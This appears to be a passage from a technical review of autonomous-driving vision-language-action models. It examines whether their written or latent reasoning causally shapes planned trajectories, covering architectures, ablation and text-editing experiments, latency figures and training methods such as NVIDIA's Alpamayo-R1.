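In another experiment, Song and colleagues tested the bypass more directly by mirroring the sideways part of the car's history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. They kept the car's current state and the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction while the trajectory followed the altered history, so the history had affected the trajectory without going through the meaning of the text. *CausalDriveBench* found a similar pattern in other models, whose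 trajectories barely changed in response to contradictory reasoning as long as the models had either images or ego history.

Even if the history strongly influences the trajectory, the text may also have a weaker influence. It might matter when the history gives little guidance, for example when the model must choose whether a stationary car should pull out. Song and colleagues used mirrored histories to test the opposite case, in which the history points clearly in one direction.

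### Later designs

More recent models also output words and motion in one sequence. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) also learns when to reason, and reports that reasoning helps mainly in complex scenes. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) introduces Curious-VLA, which writes an explanation of about 100 words, a meta-action and then a trajectory in numbers, all in 1.57 seconds. Writing coordinates as text can therefore be faster than it was in AutoVLA's comparison.

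The model in *AutoVLA-D* (2026) instead generates a draft trajectory in action tokens, then the reasoning, then a final trajectory in numbers. The reasoning can influence the final trajectory but can only describe the draft. The model can also copy the draft directly into the final trajectory, which is another way to bypass the reasoning. It scored 92.0 on NAVSIM, compared with AutoVLA's 89.1, but it also builds on a newer and larger language model.

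Its developers found that numbers worked better than action tokens for the final output, while Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. They rescale the numbers separately for each time step, which may explain part of the difference. *Counterfactual VLA* uses a related order, in which the model proposes meta-actions, reasons about their consequences and can revise them before the car acts.

Other successors stop generating the trajectory one token at a time. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) produces all the actions in a single step. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Alpamayo as passing the language model's stored attention data to a separate action expert. *BLUE* (2026) lists other attempts to save time, including one that generates parts of a structured explanation in parallel.

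Tang and colleagues reviewed 130 methods and found that language is still the dominant form of reasoning, but that a growing share of methods use predicted images, internal simulations or other representations instead. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces sentences with two to six tokens that stand for driving intentions, and a trajectory generator takes these as input. This short sequence takes much less time to generate, but it can convey little about the reasons for the manoeuvre.

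## Reasoning passed to the planner as a short plan

A designer can also limit how much information passes from reasoning to motion. A language model analyses the scene and produces a short plan, such as "slow down" or a rough path, which a separate planner turns into a trajectory. The planner would have to use this plan if it had no other input, but most planners also receive camera images and the car's speed, and can often work out much the same path without the plan.

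### DriveVLM and its fast planner

Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveVLM*, describe a model from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto that works in three stages. The scene description covers the weather, time of day, road and lane, and picks out the few objects most likely to affect the car. The scene analysis considers what is notable about each object, such as a truck's oversized cargo or a police officer's gesture, and how it may influence the car. Hierarchical planning then adds detail step by step:

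- a sequence of meta-actions from 17 categories
- a decision description, which gives the action, the object or road user it concerns, and its timing
- waypoints, which the model writes as text tokens

On its own, DriveVLM is a single-sequence model like EMMA, so it can also generate waypoints that don't depend on its text. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, its average planning error was 0.49 metres with the planning stage alone and 0.44 metres with the analysis of critical objects added. The error fell to 0.40 metres when the model also received the output of a 3D object detector as text.

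DriveVLM-Dual adds a conventional fast planner. The language model's path W_slow becomes one input to this planner, beside its own features f:

W_fast = Planner(W_slow, f)

The fast planner can override all of W_slow, including the manoeuvre. One kind of planner searches for the path with the lowest cost and uses W_slow only as its starting point. If the cost has only one local minimum, a good search finds it from any starting point, so W_slow has no effect on the result. If there are several, for example when the car could pass an obstacle on either side, the search tends to settle on one near W_slow. The other kind of planner is a neural network that takes W_slow as an input, and training determines how much the network uses it. Tian and colleagues add that the fast planner can receive W_slow "selectively", so it can also plan without it.

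On their test vehicle, the two systems ran on separate chips without waiting for each other. The language model took 410 milliseconds on average to produce a plan, or about 2.4 plans a second. A car at 15 metres per second travels about 6 metres in that time. If the fast planner ran ten times a second, it would produce about four paths for each new plan from the language model, most of them based on a plan that was already slightly out of date. To reach this speed, the researchers limited the car's language model to fewer than 4 billion parameters, while the nuScenes results come from a model with 9.6 billion. Their timing tests on the chip used outputs of 37 to 59 tokens, too short for a detailed written analysis.

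The reasoning text can affect the final trajectory only if it affects the slow path and the slow path affects the fast one. Suppose the text determines the slow path's manoeuvre in half of all scenes, and the slow path determines the final manoeuvre in half of them. The text then determines the final manoeuvre in at most half of all scenes, and possibly in none, since the two halves may not overlap.

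### When a planner has to use the message

The less a planner can learn about the manoeuvre from its other inputs, the more it must use the message. Take 100 scenes in which a car is travelling at 10 metres per second. In 40 of them a pedestrian is crossing and the car should slow down. A language model sends "slow down" or "keep speed" and is right 90% of the time. One planner receives only this message and the car's speed. Another also receives camera images, from which it can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is crossing. If the two sources make independent errors, the odds that slowing is correct are

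odds = (40/60) · 9^(±1) · 99^(±1)

The factor 9 is for the message, and the factor 99 is for the images. Each factor's exponent is +1 if its source indicates a pedestrian and −1 if it doesn't. The planner without cameras has no factor of 99.

| Planner's other inputs | Chance that slowing is right, given "slow down" | Chance that slowing is right, given "keep speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 86% | 7% |
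| Speed and images of a pedestrian | 99.8% | 88% |
| Speed and images of a clear road | 6% | 0.1% |

If each planner slows down whenever the chance is above 50%, reversing the message changes the manoeuvre in all 100 scenes for the planner without cameras and in none for the planner with cameras. In practice, the language model usually works from the same images as the planner, so they tend to make errors in the same scenes and the message adds even less.

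Designers can make a planner depend on the message by removing its cameras or by making the message more reliable than the planner's own reading of the images. If the message were right 99.9% of the time, "slow down" would raise the chance that slowing is correct to 87% even when the images showed a clear road, so a planner with cameras would follow it.

A planner given only the message "slow down" and the car's speed would have to brake equally hard for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and one 40 metres ahead, because the message does not give a distance. At 10 metres per second, stopping in time takes a deceleration of about 4.2 metres per second squared in the first case and 1.25 in the second. A longer message could pass on more of the reasoning, including the distance, but the planner would still depend on it because it has no other source of information about the scene.

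Tian and colleagues happened to run a rough test of this principle when they combined DriveVLM with different fast planners. One was a small network that plans from the car's own motion, without camera images. Adding DriveVLM reduced its average error from 0.44 to 0.31 metres. VAD, which uses camera images, improved less, from 0.37 to 0.31 metres. The collision rate fell from 0.20% to 0.13% for the planner without camera images and from 0.14% to 0.10% for VAD.

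A third planner, UniAD, seems to contradict the principle because it has cameras, yet its error fell the most, from 1.03 to 0.39 metres. But this version of UniAD did not receive the car's own speed and acceleration. In figures collected in *FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang et al., 2025), adding them alone reduces UniAD's error from 1.03 to 0.46 metres. DriveVLM does receive the car's velocity, so its path may have given UniAD the information it lacked. These results fit the principle, but they measure accuracy, and a planner with a larger error has more room to improve. A direct test would give each planner a wrong path and count how often the planner followed it.

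### Senna and its successor

Senna (2024) passes the planner a meta-action instead of a path. Its language model chooses one of three directions and one of four speed changes, so the meta-action has 12 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. A lookup table converts it into a vector, which is all the planner receives from the language model. The planner also gets information about the manoeuvre from its own camera images.

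During training, Senna's planner receives meta-actions computed from the path the human driver then took. These are always right, even when the images don't show which manoeuvre the driver will choose, so training encourages the planner to rely on them. While driving, Senna uses its language model's prediction instead, which was right for 71% of scenes in a large test set. *DriveMA* (2026) also trains its trajectory generation on meta-actions from the recorded path, using a single meta-action for the whole planning period.

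The planner's error three seconds ahead was 3.10 metres without a meta-action, 2.62 with the predicted one and 2.24 with the correct one. The planner apparently used the content of the meta-action, since its path was more accurate with the correct meta-action than with the predicted one. Correct meta-actions come from the recorded future, so no language model could get the error down to 2.24 metres by prediction alone in scenes where several manoeuvres are reasonable.

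Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Senna-2*, measured how often the planner carries out the language model's decision. They classified each planned path as a meta-action and compared it with the language model's choice, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and penalises both missed and spurious manoeuvres. Senna averaged 0.637. In one simulated drive, its language model correctly chose "decelerate", but the planner reacted too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead. In another, a car cut in, the language model wrongly chose "accelerate", and the planner did not brake in time to avoid a collision. Following the language model's decision more closely would probably have helped only in the first drive.

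Further training to make Senna-2's decision and path agree raised the average F1 score to 0.760. At-fault collisions fell from 11.1% to 7.7% of 256 simulated clips, or from about 28 clips to 20. The researchers also held the decision at "accelerate", "keep speed" or "decelerate" for an entire simulated drive on an empty road, and the car's speed changed in a clearly different way under each one. Because this test changes the decision directly, it is better evidence than the F1 score that the planner depends on the decision. But the road was empty, so the test doesn't show whether the planner would still follow "accelerate" when something in the scene called for slowing down.

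Senna-2 also passes the language model's internal features to its planner along with the meta-action. After the initial stage of training, the F1 score for agreement between the planner and the stated decision was 0.660 with only the meta-action, 0.688 with only the features, and 0.701 with both. The planner therefore agreed with the decision slightly more when it received only the features than when it received only the decision itself. If an engineer changed the meta-action from "keep speed" to "decelerate", the features would stay the same and might still push the planner towards keeping speed.

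Senna-2 treats ten runs a second as real time, but its language model cannot yet run that fast on a car's computer. Between runs, the planner uses features stored from the language model's last run. The language model in the original Senna took 0.35 to 0.58 seconds to output a decision on a powerful desktop graphics card.

### The prose before the meta-action

Even if a meta-action decides the path, any explanation written before it may have had no effect. Let R be the prose, M the meta-action and A the trajectory:

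X → R → M → A, with a direct path X → M

Changing the meta-action shows whether it affects the path, but not whether the written reasoning does, because the model may have chosen the meta-action directly from the images. To test the reasoning, an experimenter has to edit it, let the model generate a new meta-action and see whether the meta-action changes. If the experimenter keeps the old meta-action and the planner receives nothing else from the language model, editing the reasoning cannot change the path.

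A planner that receives only the meta-action cannot distinguish between reasons for it, since "slow down" for a cyclist and "slow down" for a red light are the same input. DriveVLM's decision description distinguishes these cases by naming the object along with the action. In DriveVLM-Dual, that distinction affects the fast planner only through its effect on the waypoints.

Senna shows that training on explanations can help even when the model does not write any while driving. Its language model was trained to answer questions about why the human driver had acted as they did, and leaving out these questions lowered the accuracy of its meta-actions from 71.2% to 67.9%. In the timing tests, however, the model's output was only about 11 tokens long, which is too short to include an explanation along with the decision, so the benefit must have come through the network's weights.

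### Revising the plan before acting

*Counterfactual VLA*, from NVIDIA and the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps the prose reasoning but places it between two versions of the plan. Its model resembles NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 in size and design. The model first writes meta-actions for speed, turns and lane changes, with start and end times over the next 6.4 seconds. It can then reason about what would happen if the car followed them, and write a corrected version before it generates the trajectory. In one example, the initial plan keeps the car in its lane behind a slow van near construction barriers. The model identifies the problem in its reasoning and revises the plan to change lanes early.

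To test whether the trajectory depends on the meta-actions, the researchers took an earlier version of the model, without the reasoning step, and replaced its predicted meta-actions with correct ones from the recorded drive. The error of the best of six trajectories fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. Since the network and the images stayed the same, the content of the meta-actions must have changed the trajectory. This is strong evidence of dependence, but the correct meta-actions include the timing of each manoeuvre, so they contain much more information about the recorded path than "slow down" would. They also rarely contradict the images, so the test does not show what the model would do with a plausible but wrong plan.

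The reasoning step had mixed effects. The full model reasoned in only 15% of scenes, and its error was 0.765 metres. The error rose slightly, to 0.790 metres, when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning, and to 0.932 metres when they forced it to reason in every scene. With forced reasoning, revision also reduced the meta-actions' overlap with the recorded ones from 0.913 to 0.857. This harm shows that the reasoning step can change the plan and, through it, the trajectory.

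These comparisons switch the whole reasoning step on or off, so they don't show which part of the reasoning text mattered. The training examples also came from a larger model that was given both the flawed plan and the human driver's actual plan, and explained why the human's was better. On the road, the driving model has no human plan to compare with. It may have learned which kinds of plan usually need correcting and written its reasons to fit.

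A safety system or an engineer could inspect the timed plan, written in ordinary words, and replace it before the car moves. The model reasons in 15% of scenes, where its output remains mostly readable. In the other 85% it outputs only the meta-actions, so a reader learns what the car will do but not why. Output averaged 113 tokens, compared with 257 when the model had to reason every time. A second round of training reduced the share of scenes with reasoning to 8% and the average output to 102 tokens.

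### A fixed vocabulary in place of sentences

*XCoT-VLA*, from the carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences in the driving model with two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The developers use language models only to prepare the training data. A program first identifies the manoeuvre in a recorded drive. Several vision-language models then generate possible reasons for it, and the reason with the most agreement across models becomes part of the label. The program then converts the manoeuvre and reason into tokens. A right turn with a pedestrian nearby might become "prepare for right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard".

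The driving model learns to predict these tokens and then generate a six-second trajectory from them. XPeng compared it with versions that used long text, compact tokens whose labels did not pair a reason with a manoeuvre, or no reasoning.

| Reasoning before the trajectory | Average error along the road, general scenes | Final sideways error, lane changes | Longest reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|
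| None | 1.65 m | 1.62 m | None |
| Long text | 1.44 m | 0.77 m | 279–307 ms |
| Compact tokens without paired reasons | 1.37 m | 0.71 m | Not given |
| XCoT tokens | 1.32 m | 0.65 m | 39–66 ms |

The delay depends on the length of the input, and XPeng estimates it as the time to the first token plus 3.25 milliseconds for each token. Planning 12 times a second leaves 83.3 milliseconds per plan, so only the XCoT tokens fit in that time. The measurements come from an H100, a data-centre chip, and exclude image processing and trajectory generation, so a car's computer would probably need longer.

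Long text already gives most of the improvement in lane changes. The fixed vocabulary mainly adds speed and a modest further gain in accuracy. It also makes the plan easier to control, because software can check for "yield to hazard" without interpreting a sentence. But the plan is less detailed. "Yield to hazard" does not identify the pedestrian or their location, and the model has to use the nearest available token for any reason outside the vocabulary.

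Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that a reason is correct, because the models are told what the driver did before they suggest reasons and may all choose the same plausible but mistaken one. The driving model would then learn to output that mistaken reason as a token.

The trajectory generator can use the images and the car's motion as well as the XCoT tokens, so the principle about other inputs applies here too. During training it receives correct tokens from the recorded drive, as Senna's planner does, which should make it rely on them more. The four versions in the table were trained separately, so their errors show that training with these tokens helps, but not whether the finished model would brake if someone replaced "keep speed" with "decelerate". This would be easy to test because the vocabulary is fixed.

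### Reasoning in predicted images

Zeng and colleagues replaced written reasoning with a picture of the near future. Their model generates one 128-by-192-pixel frame from the front camera's viewpoint, with the lane lines and boxes around important objects drawn in. It then plans a trajectory from this frame and the current images. They argue that a picture keeps distances and positions that a sentence would lose.

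In a comparison of four versions on nuScenes, the average error hardly differed, at 0.98 metres without reasoning, 0.97 with text and 0.96 with the predicted frame. The collision rate fell from 0.58% without reasoning to 0.53% with text, 0.50% with a mixture of text and image, and 0.40% with the predicted frame. Using the predicted frame instead of no reasoning therefore meant about 11 fewer collisions in some 6,000 test samples. Training the network to predict the future reduced the average error much more. It accounted for most of a fall from 1.22 to 0.98 metres, which was achieved without the model generating any picture while planning.

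An experiment with wrong directions gives better evidence of whether the picture affects the planned path. The researchers gave the model a correct navigation instruction while it generated the picture, then a wrong one while it planned. In the examples they show, the path mostly followed the correct route, whereas a version without the picture went badly off course. The picture seems to have outweighed the wrong instruction, but these are selected examples, and the current camera images may also have helped keep the path on the correct route.

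A person can see from the predicted frame that a pedestrian is missing, but the frame does not include a manoeuvre or a reason for one. Tang and colleagues point out that a predicted future can look plausible but misrepresent the geometry or the behaviour of other road users, which safe control depends on. To save time, the model predicts only the front view, so the frame cannot show a car approaching from behind.

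If each token covered a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, this small frame would need 384 tokens. At XPeng's 3.25 milliseconds per token, generating it would take about 1.2 seconds, roughly four times the longest delay for text in XPeng's comparison. *DynVLA* (2026) describes slow generation as a weakness of both text and images, and instead compresses the expected changes in the scene into a few tokens.

### Reasoning without words or pictures

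Latent reasoning goes further and keeps the intermediate steps as arrays of numbers that the model never converts into words. In *LaST-VLA* (2026), a driving model of this kind, planning got worse when the latent steps had no training target of their own, so the developers trained them to represent the geometry of the scene and how it will change. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes the underlying problem as latent tokens degenerating into trivial representations. A trajectory decoder given such tokens could still produce good paths by relying on the images, just as it could bypass reasoning written as text.

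LaST-VLA scored 91.3 on NAVSIM, about two points more than AutoVLA, but the survey notes that no speed is reported for it. Other latent methods are reported to run five to ten times faster than written reasoning. The saving was much smaller for OneVL, cited by Tang and colleagues, which uses six latent positions and scored 88.84 in 4.46 seconds, against 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version with written reasoning. Curious-VLA writes out its reasoning and was faster than either, though on a different system, so leaving out written reasoning does not by itself make a model fast.

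Some latent models propose and check actions as Counterfactual VLA does, but without using words. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes LCDrive, which alternates between tokens for a proposed action and tokens for its predicted outcome before making a decision. Its final trajectory may depend more strongly on these steps than other models' trajectories depend on their text. But passengers cannot read the tokens, and engineers need a separate decoder, which may translate them incorrectly.

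It is also harder to test whether the trajectory depends on the content of latent steps. An experimenter can replace "slow down" with "keep speed" because both phrases have a known meaning, but an array of numbers has no obvious opposite. Deleting the latent steps or filling them with noise shows only whether their presence matters. Copying them from another scene changes their content, but it changes everything they encode about the scene at once, so a changed trajectory would not show which part mattered.

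## A separate trajectory decoder that reads the reasoning

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a language model writes its reasoning in ordinary words, and a second network, the trajectory decoder, plans the path. The decoder can read what the language model has stored about every word, image and past position, rather than only a short message. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo et al., 2025) argues that the decisions in the text should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. The architecture makes this possible, but the decoder can also plan from the images and past positions alone.

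### From cameras to controls

The model handles each planning step as one sequence in a fixed order:

[images, ego motion, reasoning, trajectory]

Each part can depend on all the parts before it. In the paper's main experiments, the images come from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. An encoder turns a 448-by-280-pixel image into 160 tokens. Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA developed for robots and vehicles, takes these tokens and the ego history and writes the reasoning text. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about visual scenes, and added 100,000 driving examples that mark important objects and give reasons for the next action.

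The trajectory has 64 waypoints at 10 Hz, as in Alpamayo 2 Super. Wang and colleagues found that noise in recorded positions made it harder to train a model to predict positions directly. Alpamayo-R1 instead predicts two controls for each time step i, an acceleration a_i and a curvature κ_i, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. A simple model of a vehicle then converts the controls into speed s and heading θ:

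s_{i+1} = s_i + Δt · a_i

θ_{i+1} = θ_i + Δt · κ_i · s_i + ½ · Δt² · κ_i · a_i

Here Δt is 0.1 seconds, and the position advances at the average of the old and new velocities. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a bend of 50-metre radius, one step slows it to 9.8 metres per second, moves it 0.99 metres and turns it by about 1.1 degrees.

A trajectory therefore consists of 64 × 2 = 128 numbers, which the model represents in two ways. During training, Cosmos-Reason learns to predict them as 128 discrete tokens after the reasoning text, much as AutoVLA does. On the road, the model skips these tokens and the decoder generates all 128 numbers together. (The caption of the paper's overview diagram describes the decoder as converting the discrete tokens into a smooth path, but the detailed description and the timing figures both leave them out.)

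### How the decoder turns noise into a trajectory

The decoder uses flow matching, a method that learns to transform random noise into a realistic output in small steps. Let c stand for the 128 controls of a recorded drive and ε for 128 random numbers. Training mixes the two:

c_t = t · c + (1 − t) · ε

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the recorded drive at t = 1. To move from ε to c in a straight line, the numbers have to change at the constant rate c − ε. The decoder learns to predict this rate from the mixture c_t, the time t, the observations o (images and ego history) and the reasoning text R. Its loss is

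L(Θ) = E ‖v_Θ(c_t, o, R) − (c − ε)‖

Θ stands for the decoder's weights and v_Θ for the rate the decoder predicts. The bars denote the size of the prediction error, which is squared in the standard version of this loss. E is the average over training examples, noise and values of t.

When the car is driving there is no recorded c. The decoder starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size δ in the direction it predicts:

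c_{t+δ} = c_t + δ · v_Θ(c_t, o, R)

With the default δ of 0.1, this takes ten steps. If a single acceleration starts at 1 and should end at −2, the correct rate is −3, and each of the ten steps changes the acceleration by −0.3.

The text can affect the trajectory most when the scene doesn't determine the manoeuvre. Suppose that in such a scene half the recorded drivers braked at 2 metres per second squared and half kept their speed. Without the text, the best first-step prediction under squared loss, ignoring the scaling of the units, points towards the average acceleration of −1. Later steps move towards whichever manoeuvre is closer to the partly formed value, so noise above zero ends in constant speed and noise below zero ends in braking. About half the samples brake. If the decoder uses a reliable text that says "slow down", its prediction points towards −2 from the first step, and every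 sample brakes. If it ignores the text, still only half the samples brake. Because the noise can determine the manoeuvre, an experimenter who edits the text has to reuse the same noise.

Flow matching also improved the driving. Wang and colleagues compared a model that used it with one of the same size that generated the path as six learned tokens. With flow matching, the error of the best of six trajectories fell from 0.681 to 0.644 metres, and the share with comfortable acceleration rose from 44% to 97%.

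### What the decoder reads

As Cosmos-Reason processes the sequence, it stores each token's key and value vectors for every layer in the key-value cache. The decoder receives this cache for the images, the ego motion and the reasoning together. It has the same number of attention heads as Cosmos-Reason, with the same dimensions, so it can compare its own queries directly with the stored keys. In each layer, the attention output for one control is

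output = Σ_images w_j V_j + Σ_ego w_j V_j + Σ_reasoning w_j V_j + Σ_controls w_j V_j

V_j is the value vector at position j and w_j is its attention weight. The weights across all four sums add up to 1. As in a single-sequence model, nothing in the formula gives the reasoning priority, so the decoder can bypass it. A single frame from each of the two cameras gives 320 image tokens, compared with about 40 for the reasoning, although the number of tokens does not determine their influence.

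Tokens in Cosmos-Reason can't attend to later ones, so the vectors stored for the images and the ego history don't depend on the text that follows. The text can therefore affect the decoder only through the vectors at the reasoning positions. As in AutoVLA, those vectors can also carry image details that the words don't express.

Editing the displayed sentence does not by itself change the trajectory, because the decoder reads the language model's cache. In their text-replacement experiments on Alpamayo, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (*VLADriveBench*, 2026) ran the substitute words through the language model to produce a new cache before decoding the trajectory.

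As with AutoVLA, training somewhat encourages the decoder to use the reasoning text, because the labellers used the recorded future to help identify the decision stated in the text.

### Why the decoder's errors do not train the language model

A neural network learns from gradients, which pass backwards through its layers and indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. NVIDIA stops the gradients at the key-value cache, so the flow-matching loss trains the decoder but leaves Cosmos-Reason unchanged. The method comes from earlier work on robots. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from a new decoder with random initial weights can disrupt the training of the image encoder and language model it is attached to.

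The operation sg, for stop-gradient, passes numbers forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. With it, the attention output at the decoder's positions becomes

output = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

P_ab holds the attention weights from the decoder's positions to the language model's, and P_aa holds the weights among the decoder's own positions. V_b and V_a are the value vectors of the language model and the decoder, respectively. The language model's keys also pass through sg when the decoder computes its attention weights.

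The stop-gradient affects how the link between words and motion develops during training, though it doesn't restrict what the decoder can read while driving. If the decoder ignores the text, its loss cannot train Cosmos-Reason to write anything more useful. Cosmos-Reason has to learn to store information relevant to driving through its own task of predicting words and action tokens. This is partly why the robot researchers trained their language model on discrete actions, so that its internal features would contain enough information to infer the action. In Alpamayo-R1, some of that information may be at the image positions, where the decoder can read it without using the reasoning.

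### Reinforcement learning on one output, driving with another

In RL post-training, the model generates complete answers and is trained to favour those that score well, with the score based partly on whether the text and trajectory agree. This training requires the probability of each answer. Cosmos-Reason computes a probability for every token it generates, but the probability of a finished path is harder to compute with a flow-matching decoder. Wang and colleagues therefore apply RL to the reasoning text and the discrete trajectory tokens that follow it. When driving, the car follows the path produced by the decoder, which never receives those tokens.

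RL could still improve agreement between the reasoning and the decoder's path without making the path depend on the reasoning. It may teach Cosmos-Reason to write text that better predicts how the model will drive. The discrete-token predictions and the decoder's paths were both learned from recorded drives, so this text would probably match the decoder's path more often too, even if the decoder ignored it.

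RL also changes the weights that produce the cache. If the trajectory tokens come to rely on the words "slow down", the vectors stored at those words may represent the decision more clearly, and the decoder reads the same vectors. But RL can also change the queries that Cosmos-Reason computes at the trajectory tokens to attend to those words. The decoder does not inherit this change because it computes its queries with its own weights.

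If NVIDIA left the decoder unchanged after RL, it would have to read a cache that differs from the one it was trained on. Retraining it on recorded drives would adapt it to the new cache, but the flow-matching loss does not reward agreement with the text. In their account of RL, Wang and colleagues do not mention retraining the decoder. In the abstract of the January 2026 revision, they again report better agreement after RL but do not specify whether the text agrees better with the discrete tokens or with the decoder's path. They measured agreement on the most likely of six generated outputs. Since likelihood is readily available only for tokens, the measurement may describe trajectories that the car would not have followed.

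### What the words cost in time

Wang and colleagues timed the model on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. They compared it with a version that writes no reasoning and one that generates the trajectory as tokens.

| Stage | No reasoning | Alpamayo-R1 | Trajectory as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.43 ms | 3.43 ms | 3.43 ms |
| Processing the input | 16.54 ms | 16.54 ms | 16.54 ms |
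| Writing 40 reasoning tokens | None | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Generating the trajectory | 8.75 ms | 8.75 ms | 222 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms | 312 ms |

The decoder is about 25 times faster than generating the trajectory as tokens. In this test it took five steps instead of ten. Each step updated all 128 controls and took 1.75 milliseconds, the same time as generating one reasoning token.

Writing the reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed to produce a trajectory. The decoder has to wait for the complete text because it reads the vectors for every reasoning token. At 15 metres per second, the car travels about 1.5 metres before a new trajectory is ready, compared with 0.4 metres without reasoning.

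Wang and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, which allows at most 40 reasoning tokens. One of the generated texts printed in the paper, about a junction with a stop sign, has 42 words and would exceed the limit, since every word needs at least one token. Wang and colleagues also don't give the model size for their timing figures. Their RL experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter version, and the models NVIDIA has released are about 20 times as large, so the 99-millisecond figure may not apply to the released models.

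If the decoder hardly used the text, a developer could save most of this time by leaving out the reasoning during driving, but would first have to check for a presence effect.

### ORION's planning token

ORION, a driving model trained on data from the CARLA simulator, has a narrower connection between its language model and its planner. One module summarises the camera input over time. The language model then goes through three rounds of questions and answers about the general scene, the important objects and the driving decision. ORION compresses the result into a planning token, which a generative planner uses to produce the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues note that the planner receives this token's vector, not the text.

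With s for the planning token, the causal structure is

X → T → s → A, with a direct path X → s

The planner has to use the planning token s because it has no better source. But the language model can compute s from the images as well as from its answers, so a trajectory that depends entirely on s may depend very little on the words. Like the steps in latent reasoning, s has no obvious opposite, so an experimenter has to edit the answers and let ORION compute a new token.

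Alpamayo-R1's decoder has a separate vector for each word and could pick out "left" or "pedestrian" from the cache, whereas in ORION a single vector has to carry whatever the planner needs from all three answers. ORION's developers also optimised its three components together, so errors in the planned path can change how the language model forms the planning token. The stop-gradient prevents this in Alpamayo-R1. Joint training makes the planning token useful for driving, but doesn't require the language model to base it on the meaning of its answers. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, ORION's trajectory responded to changes in the text but not to its meaning, while the trajectory of Alpamayo 1.5, a later model, did respond to meaning.

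### What changed between the Alpamayo releases

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the guide to the released code, states that the downloadable 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 weights went through supervised fine-tuning only. Outside researchers who use them are therefore testing a model trained without the reward for agreement, rather than the post-trained model in the paper. NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, but many researchers still call it R1.

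Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card, it has an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone and a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. The two releases differ in several ways:

| | Released R1 (Alpamayo 1) | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Driving data | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours |
| Reasoning examples | 700,000 | 3 million |
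| Public driving datasets in training | None listed | 17 |
| RL post-training | No | Yes |
| Navigation instructions | No | Yes |
| Answers users' questions | No | Yes |

The figures for R1's training data come from the model card that NVIDIA published for that release.

Two 2026 studies that experiment on both models disagree about how they differ. Manalu and colleagues write that the models "differ only in post-training" and treat the pair as a comparison of training methods within one architecture. Nguyen and colleagues list a stronger backbone, more training data and RL, which fits NVIDIA's model cards much better. They found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly than R1 to edited reasoning, and they attributed this to RL. But the new backbone and more than four times as many reasoning examples might have produced the stronger response without RL. Isolating the effect of RL would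 require comparing the 1.5 weights from before and after post-training.

It is less clear how much the backbone changed. The independent developer sasa2000, who extracted the language model from the R1 weights, describes the original backbone in *Alpamayo-R1-10B Text-Only* as "Qwen3-VL/Cosmos-style", after a family of general vision-language models. Given this informal description, the two backbones could be more similar than their names suggest. The R1 paper's backbone scored 66.2 on the LingoQA benchmark and Alpamayo 1.5 scores 74.2, but this difference doesn't settle the question because LingoQA is among the datasets NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo 1.5.

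NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 also reports that RL improved agreement by 37%, but that figure comes from the R1 paper, where Wang and colleagues measured it on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The card gives no separate measurement for Alpamayo 1.5 and still contains an editor's reminder to update the numbers for the 10-billion-parameter version.

Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, keeps the separate diffusion-based action expert. NVIDIA says the model also went through RL post-training. Its action expert is about the same size as Alpamayo 1.5's, but its language model, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, is almost four times as large, so most of the added capacity is in the part that generates the reasoning.

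## Training on written reasons and what the driving gains show

Alpamayo-R1 learned both to write reasons and to plan by training on recorded drives, each paired with a written reason. A recording shows what the driver did but not why, so someone has to add the reason afterwards, usually knowing what happened next. How they add it determines how much a network can reduce its training error by using the text.

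### How NVIDIA added reasons to recorded drives

NVIDIA calls its training texts Chain of Causation. Its researchers had found three faults in earlier driving datasets. Some texts, such as a warning to be cautious near a person pushing a trolley, were too vague to imply a manoeuvre. Others described the weather and the road without connecting them to what the car did. Some also gave reasons the driver could not yet have known, because the labeller had watched the part of the video after the decision.

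The new labels start from two closed lists of decisions, seven for speed and eight for steering. Following the car ahead, yielding to a pedestrian and stopping at a red light are separate speed decisions. A labeller picks at most one decision from each list. Counting "none" as an option, this allows 8 × 9 = 72 combinations, or about 6.2 bits, compared with 3.6 bits for Senna's meta-actions. For the causes, labellers can name anything that bears on the decision, such as road users, traffic lights, signs, lane markings or the route.

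NVIDIA labels only clips in which the driver clearly makes a decision, and picks a keyframe in each clip as the moment of decision. When the driver reacts to an event, the keyframe is usually about half a second before the car begins to respond. If the driver is instead preparing for a manoeuvre, for example by waiting for a gap to change lanes, the keyframe can be any moment during the preparation.

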